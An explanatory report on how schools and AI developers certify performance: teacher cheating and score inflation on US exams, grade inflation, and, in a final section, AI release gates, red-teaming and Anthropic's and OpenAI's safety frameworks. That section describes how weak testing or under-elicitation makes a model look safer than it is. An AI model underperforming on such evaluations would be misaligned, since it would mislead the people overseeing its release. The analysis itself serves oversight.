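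A teacher who changes students' wrong answers after a test tends to leave two signs. One is a jump in scores that disappears the next year, when the students have a different teacher. In one suspect classroom, students gained an average of 1.7 school years in a single year and then went backwards. The other sign is an unlikely pattern of answers. If 15 students in a weak class all give the same correct answers to the last five questions, which are usually the hardest, someone may have filled them in.

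A class can have suspicious answers, or a large gain that disappears, without any cheating. It may have had a lucky year, or its teacher may have spent weeks on a topic that happened to come up. But in ordinary classrooms the two signs are almost unrelated, so we can predict how many classes should show both by chance. Suppose 1,000 classes have very suspicious answers, and 5% of ordinary classes have a large gain that disappears. We would expect about 50 of the 1,000 to show such a gain. If 150 do, about 100 of them probably cheated, though we can't be sure which ones.

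Using this method, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. The true share was probably higher. When they altered real answer sheets to imitate cheating, the method caught only 4% of cases in which a teacher had corrected three answers for a quarter of the class, but more than half of cases in which a teacher had corrected six answers for half the class. It wrongly flagged very good teachers who raised scores by that much only about 2% of the time.

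The city then let Jacob and Levitt check their results directly, which is rare in studies of misconduct. In spring 2002, a few weeks after the regular test, officials retested more than 100 classrooms under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The classrooms that Jacob and Levitt suspected most strongly had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year on the regular test, about twice the city average of 14.3, but only 12.6 points on the retest. Classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers had gained 20.6 points on the regular test and 21.1 on the retest.

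Cheating also increased when the stakes did. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached the national norm in reading, and it began holding back students in grades 3, 6 and 8 who scored too low. Cheating rose in low-scoring classrooms but not in average or high-scoring ones, where neither policy was much of a threat. By the strictest definition of cheating, the usual rate was 1.1% for each test. In a classroom one standard deviation below average, the probation policy added about 0.4 percentage points and the threat of holding students back added about 0.65. Holding students back had no direct effect on teachers' pay or jobs, so some teachers were apparently willing to cheat for their students' sake.

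Teachers also cheated more when they had more opportunity. Those who supervised their own students during the test were about 50% more likely to cheat. Those with two grades in one room were 65% less likely, probably because cheating would have meant correcting answers on two different tests. Jacob and Levitt conclude that ordinary safeguards could prevent much of this cheating at low cost.

Their figures also bear on the dispute over whether lax security explains score inflation. If reading scores had risen by 16 points in all of the 5% of classrooms, the citywide average would have risen by only 0.8 points. Undetected cheating would add to that, but flagrant cheating on this scale is too rare to produce a large gap between a whole state's exam scores and its audit scores. Such cheating matters much more to anyone judging a single school.

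### The New York Regents exams

The clearest evidence of manipulation on an exit exam comes from New York, where the state wrote the questions but teachers marked their own school's exams. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), studied 1.6 million Regents exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. A student needed at least 65 out of 100 in each of five core subjects to earn a standard Regents diploma. A score of 55 was enough for a lower-level diploma, which the state was phasing out.

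If markers treat every paper alike, the number of students at each score should change gradually, so the passing score of 65 should not be much more common than 64. Students can't aim for exactly 65, because only the markers have the chart that converts marks into a final score. Suppose the gradual pattern predicts 100 students at each score from 60 to 65, but the results show 60 students at each score from 60 to 64 and 300 at 65. That is 40 fewer students than predicted at each of the five failing scores, and 200 more at 65. We can infer that markers lifted about 200 papers, even though no single paper proves it. Economists call this pile-up bunching.

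Andrews (2016) reports that students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff, or about 6% of all core exams.

Teachers had an official opportunity to do this because state rules required them to re-mark mathematics and science papers that scored between 60 and 64. Some of the changes could have been honest corrections, but honest markers would also have lowered some scores, and their corrections would not have stopped at the cut. In mathematics and science, where markers could add single points, almost all of the extra papers landed exactly on 55 or 65. The city's tests for grades 3 to 8 also had important cut scores, but the state marked them centrally, and their scores showed no bunching.

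Dee and colleagues found no sign that pressure on schools caused the manipulation, although Campbell's law and the economic models suggest that it did. Teachers inflated 60% of near-miss scores in 2001 and 2002, before the state and city began rating schools by exam results, and 42% afterwards. Schools that had missed their federal targets inflated about as many scores as schools that had met them. In a randomised experiment that paid staff bonuses partly for exam results, teachers at eligible schools inflated slightly fewer scores than teachers at other schools.

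The researchers think that most teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. They infer this motive partly by ruling out others, so it is less certain than the manipulation itself. But it fits the finding that inflation depended on the particular group of teachers. A department's level of inflation tended to persist when the same teachers stayed, but the old level hardly predicted the new one when they all left.

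Teachers meant well, but the results were unfair. Teachers at some schools raised about a quarter of near-miss scores, while those at others raised more than half, so two students with identical papers could get different results. Black and Hispanic students were more likely overall to have their scores inflated because they were more likely to score near the cutoff. But among students near the cutoff, teachers were somewhat less likely to help Black and Hispanic students than white and Asian students. They were also less likely to help students with many absences or a record of bad behaviour.

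### How New York stopped it

The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of the scores in February 2011. That May, the Board of Regents banned schools from re-marking papers that had just missed the cut. In the June exams, the share of scores just below the 65 cut that teachers inflated fell from 62–73% to 13–17%.

The city then tried central marking, in which teachers from other schools graded the papers. In June 2012, manipulation almost disappeared at the schools that took part (0.4% of near-miss scores) but continued at the rest (12%). By June 2013, every high school in the city used central marking, and the bunching was gone. Because the ban came first, we can't tell whether central marking alone would have worked as well.

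Dee and colleagues used the reforms to study how inflated scores had affected students. They compared students who scored near 65 before and after the change, using students with higher scores to account for other trends. They found that an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, although this estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be close to zero.

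Their results imply that, of every 100 students who failed because teachers could no longer raise their scores, roughly 50 retook the exam, passed and graduated with an ordinary diploma. About 23 would not have graduated anyway because they failed another requirement. About 17 lost a diploma that an inflated score would have given them. The remaining ten or so passed later and took advanced courses, mostly in mathematics, that they would otherwise have skipped. Having to study algebra again seems to have prepared them for those courses.

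Teachers who lifted a score could not easily tell which kind of student they were helping. Across the city, the practice produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year and raised the graduation rate in the sample from 75.6% to 76.6%. Some studies of state policy found that removing an exit exam altogether had about the same effect. The researchers could not follow these graduates into work to find out what the diploma was worth.

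These results also affect how we should read other research on exams. Regression discontinuity works only if chance decides who lands just above the cut. In New York before 2011, teachers often decided this, and they favoured students who behaved well, so comparing students who scored 64 with those who scored 65 would have been misleading. Bishop counts the Regents among external exams, but for most of their recent history only the questions came from outside the school. If New York replaces the exams with assessments that schools mark themselves, it will give teachers back the discretion it took away in 2011.

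Researchers elsewhere have reached mixed conclusions about whether inflated scores help students. Dee and colleagues cite work by Rebecca Diamond and Petra Persson in Sweden, where students whose teachers inflated a grade completed an extra six months to a year of education. But Apperson, Bueno and Sass found that American students who attended middle schools where cheating took place were more likely to drop out of high school. The results may differ because a Swedish student near a grade boundary avoided a setback, while a child whose teacher had corrected a whole answer sheet may have missed extra help.

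Romania installed cameras in exam rooms to stop cheating on its school-leaving exam. Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut (2017) found that the monitoring greatly reduced fraud, but that fewer poor students then went to college. The policy did not give those students better teaching before the exam.

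## How well credits and grades certify what students know

Schools decide who passes their own courses and are often judged on how many students graduate, so credits deserve the same scrutiny as exam scores. Researchers can check credits in a similar way, by comparing students' transcripts with their scores on a test that did not affect their grades.

### National transcripts

The federal government collects transcripts from a national sample of high school graduates about once a decade. The table uses figures from the National Assessment Governing Board's *High School Graduates Earning More Credits and Better Grades Than in Past* (2022) and Sparks's *12th Graders Took Harder Courses and Got Higher GPAs* (2022). Grade point average (GPA) runs from 0 to 4, and a 3 is a B.

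| Graduating class | Average credits | Average GPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 23.6 | 2.68 |
| 2009 | 27.2 | 3.00 |
| 2019 | 28.1 | 3.11 |

The courses also looked harder. Between 1990 and 2019, the average number of mathematics credits graduates earned rose by a full credit, and the share who completed at least a standard academic curriculum rose from 41% to 84%. But from 2009 to 2019, twelfth graders' mathematics scores on NAEP fell and their science scores stayed flat. Even among students who had taken precalculus or higher, the average mathematics score fell from 189 to 184 on a scale of 0 to 300, according to the education news site The 74.

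That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because more students were taking advanced courses. Suppose 20 of 100 students take precalculus and average 190, while the other 80 average 150. The best 20 of those 80, who average 165, then also take precalculus and learn nothing extra from it. The precalculus average falls to 177.5 and the average for everyone else falls to 145, although no student knows less than before.

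Reshuffling of this kind can't explain why the average for all twelfth graders fell. But graduation rates rose over the same period, so some of the twelfth graders tested in 2019 would probably have dropped out ten years earlier. Their inclusion could lower the average even if schools were teaching as well as before.

Chalkbeat's *High school grades are up, but test scores aren't. Why?* offers two explanations for the higher grades. Teachers may have become more lenient, or students may have improved in ways the tests don't measure well. Grades usually reward homework and persistence as well as knowledge, so a rise of 0.11 could reflect some real improvement.

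Grades have risen faster in data from ACT, the testing company. Education Reform Now's *"Condition of Education 2024" Shows Contrasting Trends* (2024) cites ACT's finding that the average mathematics grade rose from 3.02 in 2010 to 3.32 in 2022. By then, more than 89% of students were getting an A or a B in each core subject. Whatever caused the rise, it is harder to tell students apart by their grades when the grades are bunched together.

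In the next NAEP results, from 2024, the average mathematics score for twelfth graders was 3 points lower than in both 2019 and 2005, according to NAEP's *Average mathematics score decreases for twelfth-graders compared to 2019*. Chalkbeat's *NAEP scores for class of 2024 show major declines* reports that 45% of students scored below the Basic level, at which students can likely find a probability from a simple table. Officials estimated that 33% were ready for college mathematics, down from 37% in 2019, although more than half of the students said a four-year college had accepted them.

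These students were in eighth grade when the pandemic closed schools, and they reported more absences than the class of 2019. Both would lower scores however students were certified. The mix of students had also changed, but NAEP's *Performance by Student Groups* notes that more of them had parents with college degrees, which would normally raise scores. The national figures show that credits and grades can rise while measured knowledge falls. To find out whether individual students earned good grades without learning the material, we need grades and test scores for the same students.

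### Good grades and remedial mathematics at UC San Diego

The University of California stopped considering the SAT and ACT for students entering from 2021, so it now depends heavily on transcripts. Applicants must complete three years of high school mathematics, and most take a fourth. The university then places admitted students who need mathematics for their major into a course, often using its own exam, which also serves as a kind of audit test for high school grades.

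UC San Diego's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025) shows that about one in eight new students who entered in 2025 placed below high school level in mathematics, and about one in twelve placed below middle school level. The first version mistakenly gave one in eight as the share below middle school level, and the workgroup corrected it the same month.

The students' transcripts were poor predictors of their placement. Of those who placed below middle school level in 2024, 94% had gone beyond the required courses, and 42% had completed precalculus or calculus. More than a quarter of the students in the lowest course had straight As in high school mathematics. Across entrants, the correlation between mathematics grades and placement results was only about 0.25, so grades accounted for about 6% of the variation in placement.

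This correlation would probably be higher among all Californian students, because the university selects applicants largely on their grades. Nearly everyone it admits has good grades, and the small differences between them can't predict much. But selection doesn't explain why a student with straight As needed a course in middle school mathematics.

Part of the explanation is that grades mean different things at different schools. When members of the workgroup built a statistical model to predict placement from transcripts, the high school a student had attended still helped predict placement after they accounted for courses and grades. The probability of seeing such large differences between schools if they all graded alike was below 0.01%, which shows that standards differ but not by how much.

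In autumn 2023, the mathematics department gave 138 students in its lowest course a test of material from grades 1 to 8, without calculators. The results showed gaps going back to elementary school. In *Crisis Construction*, a critique of the report, Bello objects that the test was anonymous and did not count, and that the department calibrated it on only five schoolchildren. The students also came from the weakest few per cent of the entering class, so the results help show what those students lacked but can't show what a typical entrant knew.

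The more serious objections concern the trend. *Math Placement Data and Early Math Courses*, from UCSD's Department of Mathematics, gives the share of each entering class that placed into the department's lower math courses. Math 2 is the lowest, and Math 3B, which the department added in 2024, covers high school material.

| Entering class | Math 2 | Math 2 or 3B | Any course below calculus |
|---|---|---|---|
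| 2020 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 13.9% |
| 2021 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 20.2% |
| 2022 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 28.3% |
| 2023 | 7.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| 2024 | 7.2% | 12.5% | 21.5% |
| 2025 | 8.5% | 11.8% | 16.5% |

Pamela Burdman points out in Just Equations' *Gazing at vs. Bridging the Math Preparation Gap* that the university raised the score needed for precalculus and banned calculators from the placement exam. Either change would have put more students in remedial courses even if students were as well prepared as before.

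The department replies that it had already discouraged calculators, and that they would not help much on an exam about concepts. It agrees that its new placement rules caused most of the jump from 7.0% to 12.5% in 2024. The department had changed the rules because 34% of students in one precalculus course failed in autumn 2023. It adjusted them again after 42% of students failed Math 3B in autumn 2024, and a year later only 15% failed. This suggests that the earlier rules had put many students in courses that were too hard for them.

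The rise from 0.5% to 6.0% came before any of these changes, so it is a better measure of declining preparation than the workgroup's headline figure. That figure, a nearly thirtyfold increase since 2020, compares students placed under different rules. The earlier comparison is also imperfect, because the department uses SAT scores for placement too, and the workgroup thinks far fewer students had to take the placement exam when everyone submitted SAT scores. But students whose SAT scores were good enough to skip the exam would rarely have ended up in the lowest course.

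By 2025, the share of students starting below calculus had fallen almost to its 2020 level, but many more of them were starting at the lowest level (last column of the table).

The university had also changed whom it admitted. Between 2021 and 2022, it doubled its intake from high schools where more than three-quarters of students are poor, learning English or in foster care. Those schools supplied 159 of the 199 additional students in Math 2 that year. Bello argues that this can't explain the later growth, because the intake from these schools then shrank. The department's figures show that it fell by 13% between 2022 and 2025, while the number of students in Math 2 and 3B more than doubled.

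The workgroup says students from these schools were arriving less prepared. The share who needed a remedial course rose from one in eight in 2021 to one in three in 2025. If the rate had stayed the same, about 615 students would have needed those courses in 2025 instead of 921. The pandemic is a likely cause, since students at poorer schools lost more learning and have recovered more slowly. The new placement rules probably also account for some of the increase.

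Most of the workgroup wants the university to reconsider admission tests, partly because SAT mathematics scores have predicted placement better than anything else for over two decades. But the workgroup acknowledges that the campus never used the scores "in a robust manner" to choose students, so dropping them is unlikely to explain a twelvefold rise in two years. Other University of California campuses dropped the tests at the same time, and their mathematics departments reported that the number of unprepared students had doubled or tripled since 2019. The much larger rise at San Diego must have had local causes too.

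### Passing students who have not learned the material

A few of the San Diego tutors suggested how students had passed. One said that a D in high school mathematics still earns credit, and that some teachers at his school had taught "life skills" in mathematics classes, using calculators and ready-made formulas. Another had heard from an athlete who said he passed mathematics without attending class because his coach had an agreement with the teachers. These are anecdotes from interviews with six tutors, but a formal review in Washington, DC, found that schools had broken the rules on a large scale.

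In late 2017, the radio station WAMU and NPR reported that Ballou High School in Washington, D.C., had graduated students who had missed months of classes. The city commissioned a review from the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, which reported in January 2018 that 937 of the district's 2,758 graduates in 2017, or 34%, had received diplomas in violation of district policy. Teachers had passed students who should have failed because of their absences. Schools had also let students who had never failed a course take it through credit recovery, a shorter route to a credit meant for students who have failed.

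The review counted broken rules, so some of the 937 may have known the material despite their absences, but there was no test to show which ones did. The violations came to light because journalists investigated one school. When outsiders rarely check a credit system, violations like these can go unnoticed. The graduation rate fell the following year, after the district began enforcing its attendance policy.

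Credit recovery courses can be hard to pass. In *The Struggle to Pass Algebra* (2017), Jessica Heppen and colleagues randomly assigned 1,224 Chicago students who had failed algebra to retake it either online or with a teacher in the room. In the online group, 66% earned the credit, compared with 76% of the other group, and the online students did worse on an algebra test afterwards. How much a recovered credit certifies depends on the district's rules and on whether anyone enforces them.

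Lenient grading is more common than rule-breaking and may do more harm. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (2025), by Jeffrey Denning and colleagues, used records from Los Angeles and Maryland to identify teachers who gave higher grades than their students' other results would predict. Students assigned to these teachers later had lower test scores, were less likely to graduate or enrol in college, and earned less. The researchers estimate that a teacher one standard deviation more generous than average reduces the combined lifetime earnings of a single year's students by about $213,000. Generous graders were also somewhat less effective at raising test scores, so leniency may not explain the whole loss.

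By contrast, the study found that when teachers were lenient only about who passed, their students were less likely to repeat a grade and more likely to graduate, with little effect in the long run. This resembles the results for the Texas and Florida students who barely passed their exit exams and gained a diploma but hardly any extra earnings. Inflating a B to an A seems to do more damage than turning a fail into a pass, perhaps because it leads many more students to think they can stop working.

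### Whether required courses raise skills

Requiring more mathematics credits has helped some students, which suggests that credits certify at least some learning. Many states raised their mathematics requirements after *A Nation at Risk*, a 1983 federal report that criticised American schools. Joshua Goodman's *The Labor of Division* (2019) compared students who finished school before and after each change. Black students took more mathematics as a result, and each additional year raised the later earnings of those affected by about 10%. White students' courses and earnings did not change.

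The higher earnings ten years later are good evidence that the extra courses taught something, because schools can't inflate pay the way they can inflate grades. Much of the gain came from students moving into jobs that required more quantitative skill. A better-looking diploma is unlikely to explain it, since employers in Texas and Florida paid little extra for a diploma. But Plunk found higher dropout rates among students who faced the most demanding course requirements, so some students may have lost a diploma while others gained skills.

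Ontario ran something like the reverse experiment when it cut high school from five years to four, removing what most people still called Grade 13. In 2003 the last five-year students and the first four-year students finished together. Both groups then entered the same universities and took the same courses, so economists could compare them directly.

Louis-Philippe Morin found that an extra year of high school mathematics was worth only about 2 marks out of 100 to students at the University of Toronto. Harry Krashinsky, who also studied students there, found that those with four years of high school did significantly worse in every subject, even after he adjusted for their being a year younger. The two studies differ on the size of the loss. Both cover only students strong enough to enter a selective university, who may be better than most at catching up, so they provide little evidence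 about students who are struggling to earn a diploma.

### What grades predict

High school grades are often the best available predictor of who will finish college, even though they are inconsistent between schools and weakly related to mathematics placement at San Diego. Elaine Allensworth and Kallie Clark (2020) followed about 55,000 graduates of Chicago's public schools who went on to four-year colleges. Grades were about five times as strongly related to college graduation as ACT scores were. They predicted graduation at every high school, although some schools graded more generously than others.

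This makes sense because a student who earns good grades for four years has to attend, hand in work and recover from setbacks in dozens of courses with different teachers. Finishing college takes the same habits. A three-hour test reveals less about those habits, but it is better evidence of whether a student can add fractions. High grades can therefore predict college completion well even when they are poor evidence that a student knows mathematics.

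Test scores predict college performance better than grades do in some settings. John Friedman and colleagues found that at a group of highly selective private colleges, SAT and ACT scores predicted first-year grades much better than high school grades did. Almost every applicant to those colleges has excellent grades, so test scores distinguish between them better. Test scores also partly reflect family background. Bello cites Saul Geiser of the University of California, Berkeley, who found that grades predicted college outcomes better than test scores did once he accounted for income and race.

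Students with good grades and low test scores can also gain a lot from attending a selective university. In the early 2000s, some University of California campuses, including San Diego, automatically admitted students near the top of their high school class, whatever their SAT scores. Chalkbeat's *What the internet backlash over remedial math at UC San Diego misses* (2025) describes a study in which economist Zachary Bleemer compared students who just qualified with nearly identical students who just missed. Those who got in earned lower grades than their classmates, but attending raised their chance of graduating on time by several percentage points and their early-career pay by several thousand dollars a year.

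The university's results since it dropped the tests are also better than many expected. *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that graduation rates have risen slightly and that more students are returning for a second year, although a faculty task force warned in 2020 that fewer might. First-year college grades have also risen, but this is weaker evidence because professors may have become more lenient too. About 3,000 current and former professors say more of their students are weak in mathematics and writing, and they want the tests back.

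Grades might not predict as well if more depended on them. Most of the research covers periods when colleges also considered test scores, which limited what a school could gain by inflating its grades. Campbell's law suggests that inflation would increase if grades were the only measure, and the best place to look for this is a country that switched suddenly from exams to teachers' judgments.

### England's teacher-assessed grades

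Students in England usually take A-level exams in three subjects at about age 18, and universities offer places based on the results. The government cancelled the exams in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, and schools set grades instead. This is the closest thing we have to a direct comparison between external exams and school-set grades, although it wasn't planned as an experiment.

In 2020, schools estimated the grade each student would have achieved. Ofqual, the exams regulator, thought the estimates were too generous and adjusted them with an algorithm that used each school's past results. The algorithm lowered about 39% of the estimates. Students protested that they were being penalised for their school's past results, and within a week the government let them keep the school's estimate wherever it was higher. In 2021, teachers set the grades themselves from students' work, with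 no statistical adjustment.

| Year | How students were graded | A-level grades at A or A* in England |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% |
| 2020 | School estimates | 38.1% |
| 2021 | Teacher assessment | 44.3% |
| 2022 | Exams, with generous grading | 35.9% |
| 2023 | Exams | 26.5% |
| 2024 | Exams | 27.6% |
| 2025 | Exams | 28.2% |

According to Ofqual's figures, the share of top grades rose by 19 percentage points in two years, during which students missed months of normal teaching. Students are very unlikely to have learned that much more, so most of the rise must have come from the change in who graded them.

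Teachers could have produced much of the increase honestly. Suppose a teacher has ten students who each have a 60% chance of getting an A in the exam. About six of them would get one, because some would have a bad day or an unlucky set of questions. But a teacher who has to predict each student's most likely grade will give all ten an A, so predictions that are fair to each student add up to a large overall increase. Sympathy for students whose schooling had suffered, and pressure from parents, could have raised grades further.

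The fall in grades after 2021 is less informative than the rise. Ofqual decided in advance to lower grades in two steps, and it has some control over how many students get each grade because examiners set the grade boundaries after students take the papers. The figures for 2022 and 2023 therefore mostly reflect that policy, and we can't use them to work out how much students knew in those years or how far the teachers' grades had overstated what students knew.

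Teacher-assessed grades also differ from credits. A credit records that a student passed one of two dozen or more courses, and the teacher mainly decides whether the student passes or fails. The English grades replaced a national exam with six passing grades, and a single grade could decide whether a student got a university place. Teachers had to assign these grades at short notice, without an established common standard. American teachers award credits every year under rules they know, and no single credit matters as much. The English results are therefore better evidence of how far grades can drift when schools suddenly have full control of them than of how many American students earn credits they don't deserve.

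## How AI developers and governments decide on release

A company that builds an AI system usually decides for itself whether to release it, much as a school decides whether its own students have passed. Since 2023, leading companies have published rules for this decision, and several governments have added their own. A deployment gate is a rule that makes a system's release, or the safeguards it needs, depend on stated evidence. Some gates use the system's test results, while others use facts about how the developer built and checked the system, such as the computing power used to build it, or about the company itself, such as its revenue.

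### High scores and low scores

At a minimum-score gate, a system passes if it reaches a set score. For example, a developer may ask testers to pose as attackers and try to get forbidden help from its system, a practice called red-teaming. The developer might require the system's safeguards to block at least 990 of 1,000 attempts. As with a school exam, everyone involved wants a high score.

A system passes a maximum-score gate by scoring at or below a set limit. Suppose a developer tests a model on 50 tasks that someone would have to complete to make a biological weapon, and any model that completes more than ten needs stronger safeguards. The developer can sell a model that completes four with the ordinary safeguards, which are cheaper and annoy fewer customers. The developer therefore gains from a low score, unlike a student taking a school exam. Testers who write confusing instructions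 or give up after one attempt will make the model look safer than it is, so the gate also needs rules about how hard testers must try.

### Anthropic's thresholds up to 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until it had adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

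The last version to work this way was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which combined both kinds of gate. Every model had to meet a baseline standard, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Anthropic ran its full set of tests when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. This meant either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts both computing power and better training methods, or six months of accumulated improvements to a model after its initial training.

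Anthropic then compared the model with several capability thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To keep the model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to argue that the model was well short of the threshold. It had to identify the most likely routes to harm, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, show that researchers with realistic resources could not draw those skills out, and forecast whether further training would change the result.

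If Anthropic could not make this case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, so an unclear result led to stronger safeguards. This matters when a model must not score above a set maximum to be released, because a developer could otherwise benefit from testing too little to find anything.

Anthropic could still sell a model that crossed the threshold, but only after meeting the ASL-3 standard, which was a minimum-score gate. Red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic also had to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft by criminals and most other attackers outside governments. If Anthropic fell short, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. As a last resort, it promised to withdraw the model or delete the weights.

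Anthropic called this approach "proportional" because the strictest safeguards would apply to the riskiest models and leave developers more freedom with the rest. That is the main argument for gates based on scores. But a score indicates the risk only if the test is good, and a poor test of dangerous skills tends to make a model look safe. The policy therefore required Anthropic to test models without the training that teaches them to refuse, and with some extra training on following instructions and using tools. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that a 2024 review found some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought these omissions were unlikely to have made it seriously underestimate its models.

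Unlike an exit exam, these gates had no fixed cut score. Anthropic stopped using prespecified tests in October 2024, saying they "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". Its staff instead wrote a report arguing that the model was safe enough, and the chief executive and another employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided whether they agreed. Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the policy that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

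### From thresholds to risk reports

Another threshold in the old policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. But it added that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and needed assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

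Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The new policy only recommends protecting model weights from theft by states, which the old policy required at its highest threshold for AI research. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low.

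The main reason Anthropic gives is competition. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet. Williams and Freund report a second reason: the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any gate that requires a score below a maximum has this problem, and it is worse when the company that wants a low score also runs the test and interprets the result.

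Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report must cover all publicly available models, and any models used only inside the company that pose significantly greater risks from misbehaviour or automated research. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

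Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, is the fourth revision of the policy since February. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. If they justify going ahead mainly by arguing that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

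Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the published version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. The reviewer then gets a nearly complete copy and has about 30 days to comment publicly on Anthropic's reasoning and what it left out. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff.

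Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, but both depend on what other companies do. If it has a model this capable, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for when all its closest competitors can make such arguments. Neither promise applies in the situation that seems most likely, where several companies are close together and some of them are less careful.

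Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain a promise it would break, and they value the information about internal models. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old promise to pause would have damaged its reputation. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, so it will be "grading its own homework". The old policy had that weakness too, since Anthropic also decided whether a model had crossed a threshold.

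### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company can "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, provided that the progress is likely to keep accelerating and is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research.

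Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and training methods that are three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. A year at double the rate would therefore bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

Anthropic published a Risk Report in August that estimated the acceleration in AI progress at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the twofold threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*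 that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase, a factor of 1.97 means about a 76-fold increase, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to be confident about a difference that small. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

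On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it stated, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that the two documents don't contradict each other, because the safety document covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing concerns the progress Anthropic expects from its research overall.

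Companies have good reason to take expectations into account, because test results show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, and a company that waits for them may act too late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and the filing did not specify which models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected. The decision was the company's judgment, and no published score could have confirmed or contradicted it.

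Declaring the threshold crossed was also less burdensome for Anthropic than it would have been a year earlier. Under version 2.2, crossing a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration would have required security strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to several plans, including ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, and further tests of its models' behaviour and safeguards, but none of these stops a release. This fits the argument that companies will be more willing to admit crossing a threshold when it brings fewer obligations, although a single case can't show that this was Anthropic's reason.

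Anthropic is still working out what follows from its decision. The rule on outside review applies when a particular model crosses the threshold, but the announcement was about the company's expected rate of progress, so it is unclear whether the next Risk Report must have an outside review.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI still ties safeguards directly to capability thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels for each area. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open up new routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

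*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that a model with High capability in biology or cybersecurity must have both strong security and protection against misuse by customers, while one with High capability in self-improvement needs only security. The commentary adds that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model and gave no details of its capability tests.

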